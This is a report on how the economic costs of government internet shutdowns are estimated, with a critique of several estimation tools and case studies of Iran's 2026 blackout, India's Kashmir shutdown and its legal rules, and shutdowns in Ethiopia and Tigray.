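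CIPESA's daily figures are much higher than Deloitte's method would suggest. The Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* used Deloitte's work to estimate the cost of a shutdown in Ethiopia at just under $0.5 million a day. CIPESA's estimate for Ethiopia a year later was $3.5 million a day.

In 2018 NetBlocks combined the Brookings and CIPESA methods in an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST). A user chooses a country, a type of shutdown and a duration, and the tool returns a dollar figure. It applies the CIPESA model in sub-Saharan Africa and the Brookings model elsewhere. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates", a qualification that news reports often omit.

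NetBlocks loaded economic data for 2020 in its last listed update, in November 2021. It also added automatic annual increases for growth in the digital economy, of 10% on the digital share in G20 countries and 20% on CIPESA's figures. If the 20% compounds, CIPESA's 2017 figures double in four years without any new evidence about shutdowns. Some of the apparent growth in the cost of African shutdowns may come from this assumption.

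### A statistical estimate and its problems

The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator is designed to estimate losses from how economies actually performed. Its method has to account for the fact that shutdowns don't happen at random. A failing economy can cause protests that lead to a shutdown, so a simple comparison might count the earlier economic trouble as an effect of the shutdown.

NetLoss works in two stages. The first predicts the likelihood and length of shutdowns from elections, previous shutdowns and conflict. The second checks whether GDP is lower where the model predicts longer shutdowns, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population. Elections are useful here because they can prompt a shutdown but, the designers argue, have little direct effect on the economy.

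The second stage produces a coefficient, and the calculator puts it into this formula:

Impact = coefficient × 100 × annual GDP × (days ÷ 365) × share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type

The Internet Society (2025) estimates that a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021 caused a loss of $83 million, or $8.3 million a day. It uses a coefficient of −0.0000085, a GDP of $10.19 trillion (adjusted for India's lower prices) and a type share of 35%. The type share is hard to justify, because it makes the estimated cost of a blackout fall if governments around the world block more apps that year.

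*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), the academic paper behind the calculator, gives two other figures for India. Including the COST tool's result, which the paper also quotes, there are four estimates of the cost of a day without internet in India.

| Estimate for one day in India | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| NetLoss worked example | 8.3 |
| *Net Loss*, main text | 67.9 |
| COST tool | 1,431 |
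| *Net Loss*, appendix | 8,025 |

The highest estimate is nearly a thousand times the lowest. Differences in the years covered and in the adjustment for local prices can explain only a small part of the gap. COST's figure looks too high. India's GDP was about $3 trillion at market exchange rates, or $8.2 billion a day, so the figure implies that more than a sixth of all output stops.

A more serious problem with the statistical method is that it can attribute economic damage from riots and fighting to the shutdown. Conflict helps to predict shutdowns in the first stage, but the second stage has no separate term for it. Tagat and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations. When they added variables for the Covid-19 pandemic, the association with GDP was no longer statistically significant. An alternative design gave a small negative effect that they could not distinguish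 from zero.

In its best-known finding, the paper reports that a one-point rise in the likelihood of a shutdown goes with a 15.6-point fall in GDP per person. The coefficient in its results seems to describe a much smaller effect, the difference between no chance of a shutdown and certainty of one. Even on that reading, a fall of about 15% is far too large to be the effect of shutdowns that mostly last a day or less. It more likely reflects other troubles in the countries that impose them.

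### The yearly totals

The worldwide totals reported in the news each January come from Top10VPN, which runs the COST tool on each major shutdown and adds up the results.

| Year | Estimated loss ($ billion) | Hours of disruption | Costliest country ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.07 | 19,207 | Iraq (2.3) |
| 2020 | 4.01 | 27,165 | India (2.8) |
| 2021 | 5.62 | 34,595 | Myanmar (2.8) |
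| 2022 | 24.61 | 46,788 | Russia (21.59) |
| 2023 | 9.13 | 58,807 | Russia (4.02) |
| 2024 | 7.69 | 70,451 | Pakistan (1.62) |
| 2025 | 19.7 | 120,095 | Russia (11.9) |

Russia accounted for almost all of the 2022 peak in shutdown costs. After invading Ukraine, Russia's government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and COST based its estimate for each day of the blocks on the size of the whole Russian economy. Shutdowns in the rest of the world cost about $3 billion that year.

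The fall in 2023 is due in large part to Top10VPN's rule of counting losses from a platform block for only 365 days. Russians still couldn't open the blocked platforms without a VPN, but the estimate no longer included the loss. Many users had probably switched to other services by then, but they would have done so gradually, while the rule cuts the counted loss from its full amount to zero after day 365.

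Some methodological choices raise the totals. Top10VPN prices a platform block as though it affected every internet user in the area, including people who never used the platform. It also counts overlapping restrictions separately, such as a mobile blackout and a social media block on fixed lines, although it says these affected people in distinct ways. For one Russian throttling measure, which accounts for $3.73 billion of the 2025 total, Top10VPN had no standard method and offered only a "high-level approximation".

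Published figures for past years also change. TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* gave 88,788 hours of disruption for 2024. Top10VPN's current figure for those hours is a fifth lower, but its cost estimate is still $7.69 billion.

Top10VPN reviews VPNs, so it has a commercial interest in public attention to shutdowns. VPN demand in Uganda rose to more than 20 times its earlier level when the internet came back in January 2026, according to Context (2026), a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Top10VPN's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Outsiders can partly check the calculations because the tool is public and Top10VPN publishes a list of the shutdowns it includes.

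### Pricing Iran's 86-day blackout

Iran's government cut most of the country off from the global internet on 28 February 2026, when war with the United States and Israel began, and started restoring access 86 days later. It had already imposed a blackout of about 20 days in January. Between January and April, four sources estimated the daily cost.

Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, gave a cost estimate in local currency equivalent to about $35.7 million. Fox News (2026) reported an estimate of $37.4 million, which Top10VPN's head of research had calculated with the COST tool. Factnameh (2026), an Iranian fact-checking organisation, estimated $40.6 million in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*. Factnameh also quotes Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, who put the direct cost at $30–40 million and the total with indirect costs at $70–80 million.

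Factnameh's calculation starts with the International Monetary Fund's figure for Iran's GDP in the previous year, $371.2 billion, which is about $1,016 million a day. Officials estimate that the digital economy accounts for 4% of GDP, or $40.6 million a day.

Multiplying each daily figure by 86 gives the following totals.

| Estimate | Per day ($ million) | 86 days ($ billion) | Share of annual GDP |
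|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi (minister) | 35.7 | 3.07 | 0.8% |
| COST tool | 37.4 | 3.22 | 0.9% |
| Factnameh | 40.6 | 3.49 | 0.9% |
| Kolahi, with indirect costs | 70–80 | 6.0–6.9 | 1.6–1.9% |

The losses range from 3.5% to almost 8% of output during the blackout alone. The OECD's narrower estimate for Egypt was 3–4% of output on each day of the shutdown.

The top three figures don't independently confirm each other. COST and Factnameh both multiply GDP by a digital share, so they should agree if they use similar inputs. Hashemi's figure of $35.7 million a day measures something different, the loss to the "core" of the digital economy plus side effects. According to Factnameh, he put the core loss at 500 billion tomans a day and the loss including side effects at 5,000 billion. The core loss alone is about $3.6 million a day, or $307 million over 86 days, less than a tenth of Factnameh's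 total for direct losses. Hashemi didn't explain how officials had calculated either number.

The dollar figure also depends on the exchange rate. The $35.7 million figure is based on a rate of 140,000 tomans to the dollar. Factnameh shows that the same loss was worth about $38 million at the central bank's average rate in January and $32 million at the free-market rate.

Kolahi's higher figure has the weakest support. He doubled the direct cost because, he said, the indirect cost was "the same amount". Factnameh finds this plausible but acknowledges that there is no documented estimate of the damage to other sectors. West's multiplier, applied to Factnameh's 4% share, gives a still higher total of about $103 million a day, or $8.9 billion for the whole blackout. The COST tool's result is far lower, even though the tool uses West's method. Either COST uses a much smaller figure for Iran's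 digital economy or it applies the multiplier differently. Tagat and colleagues complain that no clear document explains how the tool works.

All the totals also use a fixed daily rate, so they count day 86 as costing as much as day one. Some firms probably found workarounds in that time, and from April the authorities reconnected selected businesses, both of which would have lowered the daily cost. Other firms may have survived the first month and then run out of cash, which would have raised it.

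### What the estimates leave out or count twice

A short shutdown delays many purchases without preventing them. Suppose a shop sells 100 phones a day online and loses its connection for a day. If 70 of those customers come back the next day, the shop has lost 30 sales, but a formula based on daily output counts all 100 as lost. Deloitte makes this point and adds that purchases become harder to put off the longer a shutdown lasts. The formulas therefore probably overstate the cost of an afternoon's exam shutdown more than the cost of Iran's blackout, and they may well understate the cost of the blackout.

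Adding up local losses also exaggerates the national loss, because some sales move to other sellers. A customer who can't order from a firm in a cut-off district may buy from one in the next town. Totals based on revenue figures like the OECD's count some money twice if they also include losses at telecoms companies' suppliers, because part of a telecoms company's revenue pays those suppliers.

In wartime, a loss can have several causes. The formulas for Iran start from the previous year's GDP, as though the economy would have run normally with the internet on, but air strikes or closed ports would have stopped some online orders anyway. Sanctions had also already weakened the economy, so a firm that fails during a blackout may have been close to failing before it. Surveys of lost sales don't solve this problem, because shop owners can't tell how much they would have sold in a war with a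 working internet.

Official statistics also miss much informal work, such as that of unregistered traders who take orders by WhatsApp. *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2023), by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, cites evidence that internet use makes the informal economy grow faster in sub-Saharan Africa. A formula that counts only the recorded digital economy therefore leaves out some of the people a shutdown hurts most. CIPESA's model makes some allowance for informal business, according to the Internet Society.

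Hashemi said about 10 million people worked directly or indirectly in the digital economy. Factnameh's figure of $40.6 million a day would mean each of them produced about $4 a day, while Iran's GDP is about $11 a day per resident, including children. Either the minister's count includes many people who barely depend on the internet, or the 4% share leaves out much of what they produce.

Long-term investment is probably the most serious omission. If a company decides not to open a call centre in Cairo, the loss does not appear in daily output during the shutdown. Deloitte cites a study of more than 10,000 American firms in which a doubling of uncertainty was associated with an 8.7% fall in quarterly investment, but that study did not examine shutdowns. *Net Loss* found no statistically significant effect on foreign investment, though its data may be too coarse to detect one.

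Repeated shutdowns can lower the estimated cost of the next one if they shrink the digital economy. An Iranian deputy minister said in February 2026 that the digital economy had fallen from 4.72% of national output to about 4%. He gave no reason, but Factnameh suspects that shutdowns contributed. With the old share, Factnameh's formula would have given a cost of $48 million a day. If earlier blackouts caused the decline, they reduced the estimated cost of the 2026 blackout by about 15%.

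Iran's wartime blackout probably cost billions of dollars, or roughly 1–2% of a year's GDP, but the true figure could lie outside that range because nobody has a good estimate of the indirect losses. The OECD's $90 million is a credible minimum for Egypt, since it covers only one identifiable kind of revenue. Deloitte's and West's figures are useful for rough orders of magnitude. Top10VPN's totals can show where the longest and widest shutdowns hit the largest economies, but year-to-year changes may come from the counting rules. The NetLoss results for India vary too much to support any conclusion about cost.

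### Whether publishing the cost has changed anything

When NetBlocks launched COST, it reported that its advocacy manager hoped the tool would make governments "think twice". The 916 shutdowns Mitchell counts all came after the launch, and hours of disruption in Top10VPN's data rose every year from 2019 to 2025. There might have been even more disruption without the campaign, but no government has clearly cancelled a shutdown because of one of these estimates.

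The most encouraging examples involve exams. Top10VPN reports that Jordan's 2025 exam restrictions covered only messaging apps around exam centres, for at most 90 minutes at a time, and that Algeria seems to have stopped exam shutdowns that year. Cost may have been part of the reason, along with public complaints or better ways to stop cheating. Governments also give up less by keeping the internet on during exams than during the other events that prompt shutdowns.

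A published cost estimate can reassure a ruler as well as deter one. Top10VPN calculated that Uganda's 101-hour blackout around the January 2026 election cost $16 million, Context reports. A president seeking to extend four decades in power might consider that a small cost, particularly since businesses and their customers would bear most of it.

A restriction sometimes benefits the people a government wants to help. West put the cost of Saudi Arabia's 2016 block on internet calls and messaging at $465 million. Local news reports said the main purpose was to protect telecoms operators, which were losing revenue to free calls. West's formula doesn't subtract the operators' gains. Callers' losses would not have deterred officials who wanted to move money from callers to operators.

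None of the methods divides the loss between the rulers' supporters and everyone else, so none estimates the cost to the people who decide on a shutdown. Iran shows why this matters. Hashemi announced the cost of the January blackout on 26 January, so the government had its own estimate a month before it cut the internet again. According to Factnameh, officials met with digital business groups in the meantime and then prepared a scheme called "Pro Internet" to keep commercial users online during future shutdowns. By mid-April the Chamber of Commerce was preparing to invite 91,000 holders of commercial cards to register, while most Iranians remained offline.

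## India and the Kashmir shutdown of 2019 to 2021

India is hard to explain with the theory that leaders ignore a shutdown's cost when they depend on only a few people. Its national leaders need hundreds of millions of votes, its courts can overturn their orders, and software services are among its largest exports. Yet India has had far more regional shutdowns than any other country, by the Internet Society's count.

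Indian officials have shut down the internet a town or a district at a time, never across the whole country, and mostly in a few places. Jammu and Kashmir, a Himalayan region with about 1% of India's people, had 50.8% of the country's shutdowns between 2016 and 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026).

### Who may order a shutdown

Until 2017 India had no specific rules for internet shutdowns. Officials relied on Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which allowed a local magistrate to issue urgent orders to prevent a riot or a danger to life. Magistrates in India are often administrators, not judges, and they had long used the section to ban public gatherings. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), a magistrate in Gujarat used the section to block mobile data in 2015, and the state's High Court upheld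 the order because Section 144 allowed directions to "certain persons", which could include internet providers. The Supreme Court dismissed an appeal at the first hearing.

In August 2017 the central government issued rules under the Telegraph Act of 1885 that gave the power to order shutdowns to home secretaries, the civil servants who run the home ministry in New Delhi and each state's home department. If a home secretary could not act in time, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank could issue the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. A committee of three senior officials had to review each order within five working days. The rules set no maximum duration for shutdowns and did not require the orders to be published.

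Parliament replaced the Telegraph Act in 2023. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) let the same officials sign suspension orders but limit each order to 15 days and a defined area. Officials must first consider whether any other reasonable measure would be enough, and they must publish the order with reasons.

The 2024 rules do not stop a home secretary from signing a new shutdown order when the previous one expires after 15 days. SFLC.in, a digital-rights legal group in Delhi, describes similar renewals under the old rules in its analysis *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*. In Manipur, a north-eastern state where ethnic fighting broke out in May 2023, officials renewed the shutdown every five days and copied the same justification into each order. The group found that orders in Jammu and Kashmir had become more precise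 by 2025, naming localities and cell towers, but still gave stock reasons such as "anti-national elements".

The review committees are a weak check. A state's committee consists of its chief secretary, its law secretary and one other secretary, so civil servants review the work of a close colleague. The committee can cancel an order, but it includes no judge or legislator. In response to a records request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, Rajasthan's government admitted that its committee did not meet or record any findings.

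States have been almost as careless about the rest of the procedure. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* reported that some were still ordering shutdowns under Section 144, years after the 2017 rules had replaced it for this purpose. SFLC.in noticed that in December 2025 Assam's government cut mobile internet in two districts under the 1885 Act and the 2017 rules, neither of which was still in force.

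The procedure also gives officials an incentive to order shutdowns. An official who leaves the network on before a deadly riot can expect blame for the deaths, but SFLC.in points out that nobody faces a penalty for an unjustified shutdown.

### The blackout in Kashmir

India and Pakistan have both claimed Kashmir since 1947, and an armed insurgency against Indian rule began there in 1989. Article 370 of India's constitution gave the state of Jammu and Kashmir its own constitution and control over many of its affairs. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party had promised for decades to abolish this autonomy.

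In early August 2019 the authorities told tourists and Hindu pilgrims to leave the Kashmir valley, where most of the Muslims in the state of Jammu and Kashmir live. On 4 August they cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the valley. The next day the president signed an order applying the whole Indian constitution to the state, and magistrates restricted movement and gatherings. Parliament then divided the state into two territories under central control. New Delhi had been running the state directly since 2018, so no elected state government could object.

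Phone service came back in stages in autumn 2019. The Supreme Court of India's *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020) lists the orders that gradually restored the internet from January 2020.

| Period | Internet access for most people in the valley |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2019 to late January 2020 | None |
| Late January to 3 March 2020 | 2G mobile data for approved websites only, with no social media or VPNs |
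| 4 March 2020 to early February 2021 | All websites, but mobile data at 2G speed |
| From 5 February 2021 | 4G |

The allowlist grew from 329 websites on 31 January to 1,674 by 24 February. During those weeks even fixed lines reached only approved sites, and operators tied each line to a registered device. Kashmir's shutdown, usually described as lasting 550 days, therefore consisted of almost six months of blackout, about six weeks of allowlisted access and eleven months of throttling to 2G, which is enough for text messages but hardly for a video lesson. In August 2020 officials restored 4G in Ganderbal and Udhampur districts as a trial.

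The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court in 2019 that Kashmir faced physical and digital terrorism from across the border. They argued that social media could carry incitement, faked images and instructions from abroad, that officials could not separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens, and that a 2017 attempt to block only certain websites had failed. The attorney general said it would have been foolish to take no precautions.

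The threat of violence in Kashmir was real. A suicide bomber had killed 40 paramilitary police in the valley in February 2019. In 2016, the security forces' killing of a popular militant commander, Burhan Wani, had set off months of unrest in which roughly 90 people died. But the unrest the government feared in August 2019 was a reaction to its own decision to end Kashmir's autonomy, and it had chosen the date. The government had little reason to fear losing national power, because it had just won a general election and the decision was popular in much of the country. It risked losing control of the valley's streets and seeing its policy fail.

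### The Anuradha Bhasin ruling

Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition and asked the Supreme Court to restore communications. The government at first refused to hand over its shutdown orders, then produced a sample and said the full set was too hard to assemble. The judges rejected that excuse and eventually had eight orders before them, four from regional police chiefs and four confirming those.

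The court ruled on 10 January 2020, after more than five months of blackout. It held that the constitution protects free speech and trade conducted over the internet, but declined to decide whether people have a right to internet access itself. It also held that indefinite suspensions were unlawful and that any suspension had to be proportionate, meaning no wider or longer than the danger required. Officials had to publish every order so that people could challenge it, and review committees had to reassess each continuing shutdown within seven working days.

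The judges told officials to review the existing orders and to consider allowing access to hospital services, government websites and limited online banking, but did not order the government to reconnect Kashmir. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, call the ruling a missed opportunity that gave no immediate relief to 12.5 million people. Still, the first partial restoration came four days later. The ruling probably hastened it, though officials had been easing other restrictions for months.

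The government's lawyer had told the judges that the internet was never restricted in the Jammu region. The first restoration order, of 14 January, casts doubt on that claim. It allowed mobile users in five Jammu districts to open approved websites at 2G speed, which would not have been a concession if they already had normal service.

The Supreme Court considered Kashmir's internet restrictions again in May 2020, during a national Covid-19 lockdown. Doctors, teachers and businesses wanted 4G restored. The government replied that there had been 108 terrorist incidents between August 2019 and April 2020, in which 30 civilians, more than 20 members of the security forces and 76 militants had died. It added that health advice loaded well enough on 2G and that pupils could follow lessons on television.

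The judges observed that the orders covered the whole territory without explaining why every district needed them, so the orders failed the test the court had set in January. The judges again left the restriction in place, and asked a special committee of three officials to examine it, headed by the Union Home Secretary, the top civil servant in the ministry responsible for internal security. The Quint's *Govt Ignores Order On J&K Internet* reported that the petitioners brought a contempt case in June because they could see no sign that the committee existed. The government told the court in July that the committee had been meeting, though it had published nothing. Newslaundry (2024) reported that the court was still telling the authorities to publish the reviews in January 2024.

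Other governments in India followed the ruling just as loosely. Eighteen of the country's 28 states imposed at least one shutdown between 2020 and 2022, and 11 of the 18 did not publish their orders, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Curtains over Connectivity*. When campaigners asked the Supreme Court to enforce its guidelines, the judges dismissed the application because the original case was closed, Scroll.in reported. The ruling gave later challengers a legal standard to cite but did much less to change the shutdown orders that home secretaries signed.

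### What the shutdowns cost

The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that the valley lost 178.8 billion rupees, about $2.5 billion, and nearly 500,000 jobs in the four months after 5 August 2019. In August 2020 it put the loss over the whole year at 400 billion rupees, or more than $5 billion.

These estimates cover all losses to the valley's economy, whatever their cause. The four-month figure is well over half of the valley's normal output for that period, which the internet shutdown alone could hardly have caused. Tourists had left on government advice before the network went down. Curfews and protest strikes closed shops, phones didn't work for weeks, and the full-year figure also includes losses from the pandemic. The Chamber represents the firms that lost money and had reason to choose high numbers. The blackout clearly caused some of the losses, because travel agents,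 software firms and exporters of shawls and carpets couldn't reach customers elsewhere, but nobody has separated those losses from the rest.

The best-known national estimate comes from ICRIER, an economic research institute in New Delhi. Its 2018 report, *The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout*, put the cost of India's shutdowns from 2012 to 2017 at $3.04 billion, based on an estimated relationship between internet traffic and economic output.

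| Type of shutdown, 2012–2017 | Hours | Estimated loss ($ million) | Loss per hour ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet only | 12,615 | 2,370 | 188,000 |
| Mobile and fixed lines | 3,700 | 678 | 183,000 |

Cutting both mobile and fixed-line internet should cost more per hour than cutting only mobile data in the same place. The near-equal figures suggest that either the wider cuts fell on areas with smaller economies or the method misses much of the value of fixed lines. The total estimated loss is about 0.02% of India's output over the six years. Even if ICRIER missed nine-tenths of the damage, the loss would be around 0.2%, too small for a finance minister to notice in the national accounts.

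SFLC.in later attached a chapter of the ICRIER report to a court petition, along with a report by Top10VPN. The government has shown little interest in producing its own estimate. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee concluded that officials had "grossly misused" the shutdown rules and caused huge economic loss, ThePrint reported. The committee later rebuked the telecoms department for keeping no records and commissioning no study of the effects, according to Business Standard's *Parl panel pulls up DoT on internet shutdowns*. In December 2024 a member of parliament asked whether the government saw a need for an independent inquiry into the economic and social impact. The minister answered no in the Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to Telecommunication, Act 2023* (2024), saying that the internet's benefits had to be balanced against misuse by "anti-social elements" and that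 local authorities made that assessment. Those authorities have no official estimate of the economic cost when they make it.

### Whether the shutdowns kept the peace

Indian officials usually say they cut the internet to stop rumours from leading to killings. The concern is reasonable, because mobs in India murdered more than 20 people in 2017 and 2018 after false stories about child kidnappers spread, largely on WhatsApp. A district police chief facing a religious riot may have a few hundred officers and only hours to act.

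In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the political scientist Jan Rydzak tested whether shutdowns reduce violence, as officials intend. He matched shutdowns with daily records of protests and riots across India's 36 states and territories in 2016. Violence rose after shutdowns began and kept rising over successive days of unrest, by more than it did where the internet stayed on. The effect on peaceful demonstrations was unclear.

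Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march takes planning. Organisers have to agree on a route, brief stewards and tell people when to go home, which is harder without phones. A riot needs little of this planning, so a shutdown may hamper people trying to keep a protest peaceful more than it hampers rioters.

This is evidence against the official claim, but officials may have cut the internet because they already expected trouble, a possibility that also applies to Belenkov and Sedashov's later study of Indian districts. A single crisis could also have heavily influenced the results, since Kashmir had both exceptional violence and a long shutdown in 2016, the year Burhan Wani died.

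Far fewer civilians died in protests in the months after August 2019 than in 2016, but the internet shutdown is unlikely to explain the difference, because the authorities had also cut the internet in 2016, as the attorney general reminded the court. In 2019 the government also sent in tens of thousands of extra troops, detained thousands of people, including three former chief ministers, and for a time cut off even landlines. The 108 incidents the government reported to the court took place under a blackout or severe restrictions. They show that the danger persisted, but not whether faster internet would have made it worse.

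The public-order argument for a shutdown is most convincing in the first hours after a killing or an inflammatory video, when police need time to reach a neighbourhood. By the second winter of the Kashmir shutdown, the Supreme Court had told the authorities to look for a narrower measure, and they had had ample time to find one.

### Who pays

Jammu and Kashmir, Manipur and Rajasthan together had two-thirds of India's shutdowns between 2016 and 2025. Manipur had 8.1% and Rajasthan had 7.6%. Recent shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir have mostly been in small places. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page lists seven Indian cases from mid-December 2025 to January 2026, in towns and districts of Assam, Odisha, Tripura and Rajasthan. At least five of them cut only mobile internet. None affected Bengaluru, Hyderabad or Pune, where much of the software industry is.

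Unrest could explain much of this pattern even if officials ignored cost, since Kashmir and Manipur, unlike Bengaluru, have had armed conflicts. It is fairer to compare neighbouring places in the same crisis. When religious violence spread through southern Haryana in August 2023, the state government suspended mobile internet in three outlying subdivisions of Gurugram district. It left the service on in Gurugram city, where many multinational companies have offices, although a mob had killed a cleric there. This fits the idea that officials protect valuable connections, but one of the three subdivisions, Manesar, is a centre of car manufacturing.

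The areas that lose service are better described as peripheral than as poor. Jammu and Kashmir's official poverty rate was about half the national average in 2011–12, but the valley lacked influence over the people making the decision. It produced less than 1% of India's output, and Modi's party had won none of its three parliamentary seats a few months before the shutdown. The $2.5 billion loss reported by the Chamber was ruinous for the valley but equal to only about 0.1% of India's GDP. Even a government that answers to a huge electorate can treat such a loss as minor if few of its own voters share it.

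Poorer people in an affected district tend to lose the most. Human Rights Watch's *India* release, based on more than 70 interviews in places including Kashmir, Rajasthan and Manipur, describes harm to people who depend on state support. Workers on the rural jobs scheme need a connection to register their attendance, and many ration shops check a customer's identity online before handing over subsidised grain. During a mobile shutdown, a day labourer with only a phone may lose a day's pay, while an office with a fixed line can keep working.

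### From the periphery to the capital

Access Now's count for India fell from 84 shutdowns in 2024 to 65 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 21% of the world total, down from 63% in 2020. Protests prompted 47% of India's shutdowns in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and communal violence prompted another 24%.

In 2026 the shutdowns reached central Delhi. From 20 June a youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party occupied Jantar Mantar, the capital's traditional protest site, over leaked questions from the national medical entrance exam. The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026) reported that the home ministry issued six orders in seven days in July, each suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site. Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026) reported that the shutdown was the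 city's longest and led protesters to find other ways to communicate. They stayed until the education minister resigned on 25 July. The home ministry then restored the internet, and SFLC.in withdrew its legal challenge, so no court decided whether the orders had been lawful.

The movement called a second protest for 10 October, over alleged irregularities in the revision of voter lists. At the request of the police, the ministry suspended mobile internet for 24 hours within a four-kilometre radius in central Delhi. The Pioneer's *Internet services to be suspended in parts of central Delhi* (2026) reports that the police also had 57 metro stations closed and that the railways cancelled trains. The shutdown area covered about 50 square kilometres, or 3% of Delhi, and included ministries and some of the city's most expensive shops, though their fixed lines could stay on.

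The day before the protest, the Supreme Court had told the authorities not to shut down the entire metro and train network. According to Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026), the court issued contempt notices on 11 October to the Union Home Secretary, Govind Mohan, and the heads of the Delhi police and the metro. Mohan apologised unconditionally in an affidavit but defended the internet suspension as necessary for public order. The Home Ministry then objected to reports of an apology. According to Prokerala's *Oct 10 protest curbs* (2026), the ministry said that anyone answering a contempt notice has to begin with one.

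## Ethiopia and Myanmar: shutdowns in civil war and after a coup

The unrest in Kashmir never threatened India's national government. The rulers of Ethiopia and Myanmar ordered shutdowns while facing mass revolts or rebel armies, some of which could have removed them from power. Some areas of both countries stayed offline for years.

### Ethiopia's national shutdown of 2020

On the night of 29 June 2020, gunmen in Addis Ababa killed Hachalu Hundessa, a singer whose songs had become protest anthems among the Oromo, Ethiopia's largest ethnic group. By the next morning the whole country was offline. Crowds blocked roads and burned property across the Oromia region, and well over 100 people died. Some fixed lines returned after about two weeks, and mobile data, which most Ethiopians rely on, came back on 23 July.

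Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed had good reason to fear Oromo protests, which had helped force out his predecessor in 2018 and bring him to power. He had also just postponed a national election because of the pandemic. Officials said they cut the internet to stop ethnic incitement. Mobs were indeed attacking people from other ethnic groups, but the police also used those days to arrest Jawar Mohammed, the best-known Oromo opposition leader, who had a huge online following. Service returned once the streets were quiet, though soldiers and mass arrests may have done more than the shutdown to calm them.

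The order was easy to carry out because the state-owned Ethio Telecom was the country's only operator, and no private company could delay the order or question its legal basis. OpenGlobalRights' *Weaponizing internet shutdowns to evade accountability for rights violations* attributes the government's ability to restrict access so easily to this central control and to Ethiopia's lack of its own landing stations for submarine cables.

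NetBlocks estimated that the shutdown cost Ethiopia about $4.5 million a day, or roughly $100 million over 23 days. That total is about 0.1% of the country's annual GDP.

### The sale of telecom licences

The Ethiopian government was trying to sell two telecom licences to foreign investors when it ordered the shutdown. Twelve companies and consortia had expressed interest by 22 June 2020, eight days before the country went offline. The regulator invited full bids in late November, three weeks after war broke out in the northern region of Tigray, and received only two in April 2021.

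The government accepted an $850 million bid from a consortium that was led by Kenya's Safaricom and included Vodafone. It rejected a $600 million bid from South Africa's MTN as too low.

The shutdowns may have put some bidders off, but the fall from twelve expressions of interest to two bids exaggerates their effect. Expressing interest costs almost nothing, and some of the twelve were not telecoms operators. The government had also barred the new licence holders from offering mobile money, a large source of profit for operators elsewhere in East Africa. Abiy later said this rule alone had cost the sale about $500 million. Investors also faced a war and strict currency controls. Nobody has separated the effect of the shutdowns from these other causes.

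Even a slightly lower winning bid would have mattered to the government, because licence fees go straight to the treasury. If the shutdowns had lowered the bid by a tenth, the consortium would otherwise have paid about $944 million, and the state would have lost about $94 million. That is nearly as much as NetBlocks' estimate of the cost of the entire 23-day shutdown, most of which was borne by businesses and their customers.

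The winning bidders still entered the market and planned to invest billions of dollars over the following decade. Vodafone already knew the risk of shutdowns from its experience in Egypt. Investors like these probably accept shutdowns as part of working in such markets, and either lower their offers or go ahead anyway.

Ethiopia's government suspended a renewed sale of the second licence in December 2021, after rebels from Tigray advanced towards the capital. In 2023 the French operator Orange dropped its plan to buy part of Ethio Telecom. Shutdowns may have contributed to either decision, but the war and the economy are enough to explain both.

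Shutdowns continued after Safaricom began commercial service in Ethiopia in 2022 and ended the state telecom monopoly. The government cut mobile data across much of the Amhara region the following year, which meant instructing two companies instead of one.

### Tigray from 2020 to 2023

The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) dominated Ethiopia's government for almost three decades until Abiy took office, then withdrew to Tigray, its home region. On the night of 3 November 2020 its forces attacked federal army bases there, and Abiy ordered an offensive. Phone and internet service went off at about 1 a.m. on 4 November. Electricity and banking soon failed too.

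Ethio Telecom said intruders had broken into its centre in Mekelle, the regional capital, and cut the power. It released security camera footage to support this. Sabotage could explain the first night of the outage but not the next two years. Control of territory was a better predictor of who had a connection than damage to the network. Phone service returned to several towns after federal troops captured them, then disappeared again when Tigrayan forces retook Mekelle in June 2021. As federal troops left the city, some soldiers entered UNICEF's office and dismantled its satellite equipment.

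The federal government faced a serious threat to its survival in this war. By November 2021 Tigrayan forces had come within a few hundred kilometres of Addis Ababa, even though Tigray had no working public network. The shutdown failed to cripple an army that had radios and satellite phones, but it was better at delaying news. Soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum in late November 2020, and Amnesty International's detailed account appeared only three months later.

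Cutting off Tigray cost the federal government little revenue. CIPESA estimated the cost of a national shutdown at $3.5 million a day. Tigray has about 6% of Ethiopia's people, so its share by population is $210,000 a day. Over the 819 days that the Internet Society counts, the loss comes to about $172 million, a fifth of what the Safaricom consortium paid for its licence.

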